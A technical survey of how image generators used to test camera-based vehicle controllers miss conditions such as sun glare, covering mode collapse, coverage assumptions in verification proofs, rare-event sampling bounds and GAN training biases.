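# Mode collapse and blind spots in image generators used to test camera-based controllers

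## How a learned generator replaces the camera, and how conditions go missing

In some aircraft, cars and robots, a neural network called the controller turns camera images into actions such as steering or braking. Before putting it into service, engineers want to know whether the vehicle will ever leave the runway or fail to brake, but trials with real vehicles are too expensive and dangerous to settle this on their own. One method replaces the camera with a generator, a second neural network trained on recorded images to produce the images the camera would capture. A computer can then simulate the vehicle in thousands of situations and look for failures.

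The weakness of these tests is that they cover only the conditions the generator produces. If it never produces images with glare, the test can't find the failure that glare would cause, and the clean result may give an engineer false assurance that the controller is safe.

### Why images are hard to test against

A controller works in a closed loop. Its action changes the vehicle's state (position, speed and so on), which changes the next image, which in turn determines the next action. Small errors in interpreting images can add up over hundreds of rounds, so testing the network on single images is not enough.

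Good tools exist for controllers that receive the state directly as a few numbers. They divide the range of possible states into cells and compute every action the network could take in each cell. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) splits two state variables into 128 bins each, which gives 16,384 cells. But its controller reads an image, which has 128 numbers even at the reduced size of 8 by 16 pixels. Splitting each pixel's range into just two bins would give about 3 × 10³⁸ cells. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger images of 96 by 96 pixels, or 9,216 numbers.

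Size is arguably a lesser problem than specifying which images belong to the set, which has to be done before anything can be proved about it. A range of speeds is easy to write down. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling* that the set of all images with a car five metres ahead can't be written down in the same way, because the image also depends on what that car looks like, the weather and whatever else is on the road. No formula can therefore give the image from the state alone.

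### Joining the generator to the controller

Write $s$ for the state, $\pi$ for the controller, $f$ for the equations of motion and $h$ for the real camera. The camera's image depends on the state and on everything else that affects how the scene looks, written $\omega$: lighting, weather, dirt on the lens. One turn of the closed loop is then

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(h(s_t, \omega))).$$

Engineers usually know $f$ and have $\pi$, but they lack $h$. Katz and colleagues proposed training a generator to replace it. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes this generator as $g(s, z)$, where $z$ is the latent input, a short list of numbers that varies the look of the image while the state stays the same. The generator's output has the same form as the controller's input, so the two networks can be joined end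 to end into a single network that takes in only $s$ and $z$ and produces the pixels as an intermediate result.

Cai and colleagues test an emergency braking system whose state is two numbers, the distance to a stopped car and the speed. The generator takes the distance and four latent inputs and produces a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels. The controller sets the brake from that image and the speed, and two lines of arithmetic then give the distance and speed a twentieth of a second later. A failure search is any method that looks through states and latent inputs for runs in which the controller fails. Here it has six numbers to vary at each step instead of 1,024 pixels. It can sample them at random, steer towards failures, or use formal verification, which computes bounds that hold for every value in a range.

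All of these methods answer a question about the generator's images, and Cai and colleagues say plainly that safety on those images does not guarantee safety in the real world. Ma and colleagues spell out what would have to be true for the answer to carry over:

$$\sup_{s,\omega}\ \inf_z\ \| h(s,\omega) - g(s,z) \| \le \epsilon.$$

This assumption means that for every state and real condition, some latent input produces an image within $\epsilon$ of the camera's. In practice, they write, this requires enough training data and a rich enough network and latent input. The assumption is demanding because a single real condition without a near match among the generated images breaks it.

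### The kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from recorded ones. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, which here is the vehicle's state, so an engineer can generate an image of the runway as seen from, for example, three metres left of the centreline. Katz et al., Cai et al. and Ma et al. all use conditional GANs.

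A diffusion model learns to recover clean images from recorded images with added noise. To produce a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) trains a video generator in this way.

A world model predicts how a scene will unfold in response to the controller's actions, often as video, so it replaces the equations of motion as well as the camera. Geng and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a network that only draws the image for a given state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses it the same way.

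### Mode collapse and blind spots

A "mode" is a cluster of similar images in the training data, such as runway pictures with a painted dash in view. Mode collapse is a generator's failure to reproduce some of these kinds. Usage varies. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a way to measure the problem, reserves "mode collapse" for regions where the generator puts too many images and uses "mode dropping" for regions where it puts too few. (Model collapse, despite the name, is something else: *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses it for the decay of a model that developers retrain on its own output.)

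"Blind spot" is a broader term than "mode collapse" and more useful for safety testing. It means a real condition that the generator cannot produce, or produces far too rarely. Mode collapse is one of several causes, and a generator that reproduces its training data perfectly can still have blind spots.

### Five ways a condition goes missing

A condition can be missing from a generator because nobody recorded it. Katz and colleagues took their 10,000 training images from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. If no image in such a collection shows a low sun shining into the lens, the generator cannot learn glare from it, even with a bigger network or longer training. Road data have the same gap for the events that matter most. Collisions, near-misses and extreme cut-ins are "exceedingly sparse" in driving logs, according to the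 survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026).

*Training can lose a condition that the recordings contain.* Suppose twenty out of ten thousand recorded images show a stray streak of old paint. The GAN generator of Katz and colleagues learns by minimising the average of $\log(1 - D(g(s,z), s))$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. That average covers only generated images, so leaving out the streak does not directly increase it. The discriminator can discourage the omission only indirectly, by giving the other images lower scores when they appear too often. Training can also lose larger features. One simplified generator in the same study appeared to produce only the gaps between the centreline dashes, although the training images had dashes in them.

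Diffusion training counts every recorded image, which helps, but the loss is averaged over the whole picture, so an error in a few pixels barely changes it. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports that a model trained with the plain loss produced good-looking routine video but modelled nearby road users poorly. The remedy was to give extra weight to the parts of the image those road users occupy.

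*The generator can produce a condition that the search excludes.* Katz and colleagues trained with two latent inputs between −1 and 1, then cut the range to ±0.8 because values near the edge often gave images with artefacts. The reason was sound, and their measure of coverage hardly got worse. But the cut removes 36 per cent of the latent square, and artefacts near the edge are not always easy to tell from a sensor fault. If the striped frames of a failing sensor appeared only when one latent input rose above 0.9, a search within the smaller range would miss them.

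The braking system is a more drastic case. Cai and colleagues list its four latent inputs as standard normal (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), but their analysis covers only ±0.01 of each. If training did draw from that bell curve, the analysis covers about four in every billion draws. It may miss far fewer of the possible images than that figure suggests, because a generator's images can change little as its latent inputs vary. The ranges are kept small because wider ones make verification harder, and Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges will need better tools.

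*No latent input can express it.* For the colour version of the braking task, Akinwande and colleagues give their generator a single latent input, the height of the sun between 0° and 90°. The advantage over unlabelled noise is that a reader knows exactly which conditions the result covers, but no setting produces a stray marking or a dead row of pixels. Geng and colleagues use no latent input, so each state has exactly one image. If the training data showed the same state a hundred times, once with a tyre mark across the lane, such a model would still have to produce one image, and a squared-error loss would pull that image towards the average, with the mark at about a hundredth of its strength.

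Geng and colleagues deliberately removed the latent input. They argue that because its values have no physical meaning, verifiers must allow a wide range of them, which produces a far larger set of images than the real camera ever does. On their four benchmarks, the computed safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower without the latent input. The argument holds for a scene that looks the same whenever the state is the same. It is weaker for a road in changing light, which they concede their model may not be able to handle. A set of images can also include many that the camera would never produce and still contain none with glare.

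*The condition appears, but with the wrong consequence.* A world model might show glare on the windscreen and a pedestrian stepping out, then show the car driving on through an empty street. Every frame looks plausible, but the collision is missing. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* traces this to recordings in which risky moments nearly always end safely. Such recordings are a source of optimism bias, the term used here for a world model's tendency to show a safe or successful outcome where the real one is a failure.

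### Missing support and missing weight

A condition has missing support if no latent input makes the generator produce it. No failure search over that generator can find such a condition. A condition has missing weight if the generator can produce it but does so far less often than it occurs in reality.

Missing weight does its damage through random sampling. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from random starting points in each cell of the braking problem. Suppose that on real roads one run in a thousand meets a stray marking that makes the controller fail. Five thousand real runs would meet it about five times, and would miss it altogether with a probability of less than one per cent. If the generator draws the marking in only one run in 100,000, the same number of simulations misses it with a probability of about 95 per cent. A verifier that covers every latent input in the range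 does not have this problem, since it treats rare and common images alike, and a search that steers towards failures may also get there. Neither can do anything about missing support. (A range cut down to ±0.01 turns the one into the other: whatever lies outside might as well not exist.)

Coverage is usually measured by recall, the share of real reference images that have a close match among the images the generator can produce. *CADMA* gives an idealised form of recall as the probability that a real image lies within the support of the generator's distribution. Under that definition, a condition is covered whether it appears in half of the generated images or one in a million. Measures computed from finite samples can also mislead, since one generated image may lie close to many real ones and make all of them look covered. In one test, *CADMA* started with generated points spread over seven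 clusters and gradually moved the points in six of them into the seventh. Several established measures still gave high scores after most of those points had moved. A high recall score is therefore some evidence against missing support, at least for conditions in the reference images, but it is a poor guide to how often the generator produces each one.

### When the search repeats itself

A failure search can return the same failure repeatedly for reasons unrelated to the generator. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely way to make a system fail, is known for this. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it kept finding failures similar to earlier ones. At a simulated crosswalk, it strongly favoured runs in which the car had already stopped and a pedestrian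 walked up too close to it. They added a reward for failures that differ from earlier ones.

The term mode collapse is also used, confusingly, when a search for failures keeps finding similar ones. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, apply it to adaptive stress testing of a commercial truck's planning software. The search only adds noise to the truck's estimate of where the nearest vehicle is, and uses no image generator. It caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs, and Warner and colleagues describe the failures as following a single similar pattern, although their own cluster analysis sorts them into three groups. A second search method, which trains a diffusion model to produce noise that causes failures, reached only 3.1 per cent, but its failures were more varied and more likely to occur.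 The number of failures is thus a poor guide to the number of kinds. *Dynasto* (2026), another search method for driving systems, found roughly 200 distinct failures that reduced to about 12 patterns for each system under test.

The two problems can also occur together. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* warns that when engineers steer a diffusion model towards hazardous scenes, the steering may collapse onto a narrow set of cases. Testers can use real images to help tell the problems apart. They take a photograph of the missing condition, with the state in which the camera took it, and look for the latent input whose image comes closest, as Katz and colleagues do for each of their training images. If they find a close match within the range under test, the generator can draw the condition and the search has missed it. If no image comes close, a better search will not help.

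## Mathematical results: how an omission becomes false assurance

Ma and colleagues assume that the generator can always produce an image within a distance ε of the camera's image. From this coverage condition they prove that a controller that is safe on the generator's images is also safe in reality. The proof is short and correct, but the coverage condition fails when the camera's image contains glare that the generator cannot reproduce to within ε.

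### From the generator to the real vehicle

Start a real vehicle and a simulated one in the same state $s_0$. Let $S_t$ be the set of all states the real vehicle could be in after $t$ steps, whatever the lighting and weather. Let $\hat S_t$ be the matching set for the simulation, where the verifier allows every latent input and also pads each generated image by ε:

$$\hat S_{t+1} = \{\, f(s,\pi(o)) \;:\; s \in \hat S_t,\ z \in Z,\ \|o - g(s,z)\| \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

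Ma and colleagues show by induction that $S_t$ always lies inside $\hat S_t$. At the start, both sets contain only $s_0$. Suppose the claim holds at step $t$. By the coverage condition, any image the camera produces from a state the real vehicle could be in at that step lies within ε of one the generator can produce, so the verifier has already accounted for that image and the controller's resulting action. The vehicle's next state is therefore in $\hat S_{t+1}$. It follows that if every state in $\hat S_t$ is safe, so is every state in $S_t$.

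The proof holds only if the coverage condition is met at every step. If a low sun at step 37 produces an image outside the padded set, the real vehicle may leave $\hat S$, and the proof guarantees nothing about what happens afterwards.

The second theorem deals with the choice of starting state. Ma and colleagues draw $N$ starting states at random, verify each one over a fixed number of steps, and count the number $V$ that pass. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

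$$\Pr[\text{safe}] \;\ge\; \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

They used 2,000 starting states. With δ = 0.05, the square root comes to 0.030, so if all 2,000 pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 97 per cent of starting states are safe.

That 95 per cent accounts only for bad luck in drawing the starting states. The theorem holds "under Assumption 1", the coverage condition, and δ does not include the chance that this condition is false. Ma and colleagues report no value of ε for any of their three generators. For their model car, they fine-tuned a generator from a driving simulator on 400 hand-labelled images of a miniature city. The guarantee for that car therefore requires that generator to be able to produce a near match for anything the car's camera could record there. They also trained a small network to copy the larger generator, because a small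 one is easier to verify, but the copy can lose visual conditions that the larger generator covers.

### No good value of ε

An engineer might try to include glare by choosing a larger ε. Suppose an image has 8 by 16 pixels, the size Ma and colleagues use, and brightness runs from 0 to 1, with the tarmac at 0.3 and the painted centreline at 0.9. Sun glare turns a patch of tarmac fully white. If the generator never produces glare, its closest image differs from the camera's by 0.7 in each pixel of the patch.

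With ε = 0.05, the coverage condition is false. The verifier may still certify the controller, but the theorem no longer applies to the real vehicle.

With ε = 0.7, the condition may be true, but every tarmac pixel can take any value from 0 to 1 and every centreline pixel any value from 0.2 to 1. The padded set includes pictures with no centreline and pictures with a centreline in the wrong place. A controller that steers by the line will steer in almost any direction on such images, so the computed set of states soon spreads beyond the runway. Only controllers that largely ignore the camera are likely to pass.

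There is little room for padding even without glare. On a braking task with four varying quantities, Geng and colleagues' best method left 56 per cent of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds, even with no latent input and no padding for ε.

Measuring the distance in actions instead of pixels avoids part of the problem. Geng and colleagues argue that a generator needs to match the camera only in what the controller responds to, and one of their results supports this. On a task in which a car has to climb a hill, training on images alone gave a slightly smaller pixel error than training on images and actions together (0.0023 against 0.0029), but its error in the controller's action was 13 times larger. Harmless glare would add nothing to a distance measured in actions. But the glare that matters for safety does change the action, so engineers would still face the choice between a false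 condition and a useless one in the cases they are looking for.

### Measuring the gap

An engineer can try to estimate ε from real images. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) gives a bound of this kind for the gap between a system and its model. The method draws $N$ cases at random, compares the system with its model in each, and takes the largest gap. With confidence $1-(1-p)^N$, the gap is no larger than this value in at least a share $1-p$ of all cases. With 3,000 comparisons, for example, the largest measured gap covers at least 99.9 per cent of cases with 95 per cent confidence.

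The coverage condition requires 100 per cent, and a condition present in one image out of 2,000 can fall entirely within the remaining 0.1 per cent. The result also applies only to the distribution that supplied the cases. If the 3,000 images come from the same sunny-afternoon recordings as the training data, the measured gap will be small however large the gap is at sunset. If they come from real service and one in 200 has glare, about 15 of them will show it and the measured gap will be large, so the engineer will at least know that there is no usable ε.

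*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) goes further and bounds the gap over the whole state space, though again only with a stated probability and for given values of several constants. The gap concerns an average over random disturbances, and an event that occurs one time in 200 hardly changes an average. The state space would also have to include glare as a variable, which a state space of only position and speed does not.

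A third approach assesses the match separately, using its own data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) first verifies an abstract model of the system in one environment. It then uses new runs from the environment where the system will operate to calculate how confident one can be that the model still describes the system there. This is the right structure because it quantifies doubt about the model separately, but it can require many real runs. If glare occurs in 0.5 per cent of them, an engineer needs about 600 to have a 95 per cent chance of recording it at least once.

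### Glare in one run out of 200

Suppose glare occurs in 0.5 per cent of an aircraft's runs along the taxiway and makes the controller fail in 40 per cent of those, and nothing else makes it fail. The true failure rate is then 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.2 per cent, or one run in 500. An engineer tests the controller in 30,000 simulated runs, using a generator that never produces glare, and sees no failures.

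Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give an exact way to turn this into an upper bound. With $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the bound is the largest failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would still occur with probability at least δ. For zero failures this means solving $(1-q)^n = \delta$, so

$$\bar q = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for } \delta = 0.05.$$

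For 30,000 clean runs the bound is 0.01 per cent. The true rate is 20 times higher.

The arithmetic is correct, and a better interval would not help. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) compares several intervals for this kind of problem. The usual textbook interval has a width proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate, so with no failures it shrinks to a single point at zero. The exact interval avoids this problem and always achieves at least its stated confidence level. Its two-sided version gives an upper limit of 0.012 per cent here, which is a valid bound on the failure rate under a generator that produces no glare.

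Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that their bound assumes a simulator that exactly represents the real system, and that this assumption never quite holds. They also calculate how a mismatch affects the confidence, using α for the most by which the real failure rate may exceed the simulated one. In the glare example, the simulated rate is zero and the real rate is 0.2 per cent, so α must be at least 0.2 per cent. By their formula, any α above 0.01 per cent reduces the guaranteed confidence from 95 per cent to zero.

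Vincent and colleagues correct the bound by adding α to it. With α = 0.2 per cent, the engineer would report "at most 0.21 per cent", which would be true. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, where they changed the noise in its starting position, the corrected bounds held whenever the real gap was within α. But they knew the gap in these tests because they had created it. They concede that specifying α may be challenging. For a blind spot, it amounts to knowing how often the missing condition makes the controller fail, which the test was meant to find out.

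A generator that draws glare too seldom is harder to recognise as a problem, since an engineer who looks through enough images will find some glare in them. The chance of a clean result changes very quickly with the weight:

| Glare in the generator | Failure rate in the generator | Chance that all 30,000 runs are clean |
|---|---|---|
| True weight (0.5% of runs) | 0.2% | less than 1 in 10²⁶ |
| One tenth | 0.02% | 0.25% |
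| One hundredth | 0.002% | 55% |
| One thousandth | 0.0002% | 94% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

It would take 1,500 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure at the true weight, and 150,000 runs at one hundredth of that weight.

Comparing several controllers can make the false assurance worse. Vincent and colleagues show that if an engineer tests 20 controllers and keeps the one with the lowest bound, 95 per cent confidence can drop to 36 per cent, because that bound may be lowest only by luck. They give a correction for this, but no such correction exists for the blind spot. Failures in glare do not count against any of the 20, so the chosen controller may well be one that does better in ordinary light at the expense of its performance in glare.

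### What a better search can recover

A search that steers towards failures can recover from missing weight because it looks for the latent input with the smallest safety margin. That minimum depends on which images the generator can produce and not on how often it produces them. If glare takes up only one part in 20,000 of the latent space, it is still there to be found. The cross-entropy method, for instance, runs a batch of simulations, keeps the most dangerous few per cent, shifts the sampling towards them, and repeats. If faint glare already pushes the aircraft slightly off the centreline, each round moves closer to strong glare. (If the margin gives no such hint and glare is an isolated speck in the latent space, the search may miss it anyway.)

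With missing support, the minimum itself is wrong, because the search compares only images without glare.

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) draws nearly the same distinction for generators that learn how images vary. A "necessary subset" property, which matters for worst-case testing, means that the learned set includes the variations in the data. A "sufficient likelihood" property, which matters for random sampling, means that the learned set gives those variations enough probability. The paper proves that a conditional variational autoencoder, a generator that learns by compressing and reconstructing images, has both properties if its training succeeds well enough. The proof concerns only variations present in the data, so it does not cover glare that nobody recorded. Training often falls short even on recorded conditions, and it takes audits of actual generators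 to explain why and to measure recall.

After finding a failure, an engineer must also estimate how often it occurs. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used the cross-entropy method to find 2 to 20 times as many dangerous highway situations as plain sampling. They then weighted each one by its probability under a model of normal traffic, the base distribution, learned from recordings of real highways. They note that the accident probability is "only meaningful insofar as the base distribution" can be estimated. If the base distribution gives glare a hundredth of its true probability, the search can still find the glare failure, but the weighting will put its probability at 0.002 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. An engineer who knows from weather records how often the sun is low can correct that figure, but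 only after the search has found the failure.

### How far apart two failure rates can be

A more general result limits the damage from any mismatch, including ones nobody has thought of. It uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, which *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) defines in the standard way as

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

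The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event $A$. "The controller fails" is an event, so the real and simulated failure rates can't differ by more than the distance between real and simulated runs. In the glare example, the generator's runs match reality except for the missing 0.5 per cent, so the distance is 0.5 per cent. The actual error of 0.2 per cent is within this bound. But to support a claimed failure rate of 0.01 per cent in this way, the distance would have to be smaller than 0.01 per cent, which allows a mismatch in fewer than one run in 10,000.

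Usually nobody knows the distance for whole runs, and an engineer has to build it up from single steps. Imagine the real and simulated vehicles running side by side from the same state. As long as both controllers take the same action, the vehicles stay together. If the distance at each step is at most $d$, one can pair the random draws so that the vehicles part with a probability of at most $d$ at each step, and they stay together for all $T$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-d)^T$. Therefore

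$$|q_{\text{real}} - q_{\text{sim}}| \;\le\; 1 - (1-d)^T \;\le\; Td.$$

With $d$ = 0.5 per cent and $T$ = 200, the first bound is 63 per cent. The second is 100 per cent, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than that. Ma and colleagues measured their controllers' driving in runs of 200 steps, which last only ten seconds at 20 images a second. So a mismatch that looks negligible at each step allows a real failure rate of 63 per cent when the simulated rate is zero.

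The bound describes the worst case, and real errors are usually much smaller, but the bound is hard to improve in general. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the slower growth by tracking how much the true and modelled distributions still overlap after each step, whereas the older method added up the errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites that work as evidence that sharper analysis can do little more to tighten the bound, and concludes that improvements must come from how developers train the simulator.

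A generator with ten latent inputs produces images that lie on a surface of at most ten dimensions within a 128-dimensional space. Real camera images contain random noise and almost never fall exactly on that surface, so the total variation distance between the two sets of images is 1 and the bound gives no information. The bound becomes informative only when applied to something coarser, such as the controller's actions, where an engineer can count how often real and generated images lead to different steering.

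### Glare that lasts

The step-by-step bound also requires $d$ to hold whatever has happened earlier in the run. Glare violates this condition badly because, once the sun is in the lens, the next real image will almost certainly have glare too. A generator that ignores the previous frame is therefore wrong at nearly every step from then on.

Compare two generators that both put glare in 0.5 per cent of their frames. The first draws its latent input once per run and keeps it, so 0.5 per cent of runs have glare throughout. In 30,000 runs that makes about 150 runs with glare. The second draws a new latent input for every frame. Now 63 per cent of 200-frame runs contain at least one frame with glare, and anyone browsing the images would conclude that the generator covers glare very well. But the probability of ten glared frames in a row is

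$$0.005^{10} \approx 10^{-23},$$

and 30,000 runs will never contain such a sequence in practice. An audit that counts frames would give the two generators the same score.

The difference matters because a vehicle often survives a brief error. Suppose glare makes the aircraft drift sideways at one metre per second. At 20 frames a second, the aircraft drifts five centimetres during a single frame with glare, and the controller corrects this on the next frame, but over ten such frames in a row it drifts half a metre.

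Experiments with simulated perception errors support this. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a self-driving car that repeatedly lost sight of the vehicle in front. Collisions fell as the detection rate rose to about 75 per cent, after which the success rate levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short enough. Tests should therefore cover both how often errors occur and how long they last, because a generator that reproduces their frequency correctly can still get their duration badly wrong.

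Whether a perception error persists from frame to frame depends on its cause. *The missing link* (2021), which proposes a way to argue that a perception system is safe, uses the example of a car turning left across oncoming traffic. Several position errors in a row can give a wrong estimate of the oncoming car's speed and lead to a dangerous turn. One may treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but an error caused by the way the oncoming car's surface reflects light will keep recurring. Glare, an odd road marking or a row of dead pixels would surely cause recurring errors too.

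Formal verification in the style of Ma and colleagues does not have this problem, provided the generator can produce glare. Their $\hat S_t$ allows any latent input at any step, so it includes ten glared frames in a row. It also includes glare that flickers on and off 20 times a second, which sunlight does not do, and this is another reason the computed sets get so wide.

### An estimate six times too low

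A search steered toward failures can return a wrong failure rate with a small error bar, even when the simulator is perfect. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are common and then weights each draw to compensate.

Let $X$ be a random number from the standard bell curve, and let the system fail if $X \ge \gamma$ or $X \le -k\gamma$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 3. Suppose the search has found only the first of these two separate failure regions, so the sampler draws from a bell curve centred on $\gamma$. Theorem 2 shows that the true relative error of this method grows exponentially with $\gamma$, but that with any reasonable number of draws the estimate settles close to $P(X \ge \gamma)$, the probability of the first region alone, and the *measured* relative error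 stays modest.

If γ = 4 and $k$ = 0.9, the system fails above 4 or below −3.6. The probabilities are 0.0032 and 0.0159 per cent, a total of 0.0191 per cent. A sampler centred on 4 will almost always miss the lower region, which is the more likely of the two, and report about 0.0032 per cent, about a sixth of the true total. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 2 per cent of the estimate, so the result would look precise and stable to an engineer.

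The method is unbiased. About one draw in 70 trillion lands below −3.6, and it carries a weight of more than five billion, so the average is correct over an enormous number of repetitions. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that in practice all the draws land near the region the sampler was built around, and the results look as if the failure set were smaller. The error bar measures the scatter among the draws, so a region without any draws doesn't affect it.

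Arief and colleagues also saw the effect in experiments. In a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one. Its estimates were about 50 per cent too low, although the reported relative error was below 5 per cent for most settings.

The theorem concerns a sampler that misses a failure region that exists in the simulation, the one below −3.6. The distribution of $X$ is known exactly, and a better sampler would find the failures. The theorem applies almost directly to a search over a generator with two kinds of failure in it, where the latent input often does come from a bell curve. It applies less closely to glare with missing weight, because the generator's distribution is itself wrong and perfect sampling would converge on the wrong rate. With missing support, no draw lands in the missing region even once in 70 trillion. In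 all three cases, the error bars are computed from the draws, so they can't reflect a region that was never sampled.

### A deliberate upper bound

Arief and colleagues propose deliberately overestimating the failure rate instead of estimating it directly. They first run a batch of simulations and label each as safe or failed. From these they construct a set that is certain to contain all failures, along with some safe cases. They then look for the most likely point in each part of this set and sample around all of those points. The result is an upper bound on the failure rate, up to a small sampling error. The bound stays valid, though less tight, if the classifier that draws the set's boundary is poor.

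The certainty comes from an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a case fails, every more extreme case fails too. Suppose the two inputs are the strength of the glare and its duration. If the controller copes with strength 0.6 for eight frames, then by assumption it copes with any glare that is both weaker and shorter. Each safe run clears a whole rectangle of inputs, and everything outside the rectangles counts as a possible failure.

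In the two-dimensional problem, these bounds always enclosed the true probability, even when the first batch came from the same simple method that had missed a region. In a car-following problem with 15 random inputs, Arief and colleagues estimated that checking a crash rate of one in 100 million takes about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for image generators. A controller might hand over to a backup when the image is completely white and fail only in moderate glare. The latent inputs of a GAN also have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect a value of 0.8 to be more dangerous than 0.3. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a mapping to a space where the assumption holds, but leave this to future work. The first paper also assumes that inputs follow a bell curve, while the longer one allows most distributions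 without heavy tails.

More importantly for blind spots, the method enlarges the set only within the inputs the simulator has. It is conservative about glare if glare is one of those inputs, but otherwise the certified upper bound omits glare, just as the ordinary estimate did.

### A failure found and a failure not found

When a search finds a failure, it returns a state and a latent input, and an engineer can look at the images they produce. The failure may be a false alarm. Ma and colleagues' induction shows only that the simulated set of states contains the real one, so the simulated vehicle can crash in ways the real one never would. The engineer can check whether the failure is real by recreating the scene on a test track with a lamp in place of the sun. The image's rarity in the generator does not affect this check.

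A clean result contains no failures to examine, and its value depends on how well the generator covers the condition being tested. Suppose the engineer in the glare example initially gives the controller a 50 per cent probability of having the glare failure. If the generator produces glare at its true frequency, 30,000 clean runs almost rule out the failure. At one hundredth of that frequency, a controller with the failure would still have a 55 per cent chance of passing all 30,000 runs, so a clean result lowers the probability of the failure only to 35 per cent. If the generator cannot produce glare, the probability stays at 50 per cent however many clean runs there are.

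## Audits of generators: what they leave out and why

Engineers can check part of a generator's coverage by comparing its images with real ones. Most published comparisons use photographs of objects, rooms and faces rather than views from a vehicle. They still show what generators tend to leave out, and training experiments explain some of the reasons.

### Too few recordings

Suppose a condition appears in one image out of 20,000. The probability that a training set of 10,000 independent images contains no example is

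$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1/2} \approx 61\%.$$

An engineer would need about 60,000 images for a 95 per cent chance of recording it even once.

Vehicle recordings are even more likely to miss rare conditions because neighbouring images are nearly identical. Suppose the 10,000 images come from 20 drives, and a low sun shines into the lens throughout one drive in 200. Glare makes up 0.5 per cent of all driving images, so 10,000 independent images would include about 50 with glare. But the probability that none of the 20 drives has glare is 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent. When a condition lasts, the chance of recording it depends far more on the number of drives than on the number of images.

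A few examples may not be enough either. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists two problems that small datasets add to the usual ones. The network may overfit and reproduce only its training images, and its output may lack variety because the data are sparse or unbalanced.

### What GAN training rewards

*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (Li and Malik, 2018) discusses two theoretical explanations for why GANs drop modes present in the data. The first is the discriminator's limited size. A discriminator can discourage the generator from dropping a mode only if it can detect the omission. If its number of parameters grows only polynomially with the size of the data, it generally can't, and the generator can drop an exponential number of modes.

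The second explanation is the training objective. Let $p$ be the distribution of real images and $q$ that of generated ones. Under idealised assumptions, the common form of GAN training minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, minus a bounded quantity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx.$$

The divergence $D(q \| p)$ is the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over generated images, where $p$ is the distribution of real images and $q$ is the generator's. If a generator copies reality perfectly except that it never draws the 0.5 per cent of images with glare, then $q = p/0.995$ for all other images and the divergence is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005. If a generator does draw glare but 0.5 per cent of its images show something impossible, such as a runway with two horizons, then $p$ is zero for those images and the divergence is infinite. So if training can't get glare to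 look right, leaving it out gives a much lower divergence than drawing it badly. Maximum likelihood training minimises the divergence with $p$ and $q$ swapped, which is infinite for the generator that omits glare and about 0.005 for the one that draws impossible images.

Li and Malik warn against taking this derivation too literally, because it assumes an infinitely powerful discriminator and access to the true distribution of images. With a finite training set, the reverse divergence is undefined for a generator that produces anything new. The calculation gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

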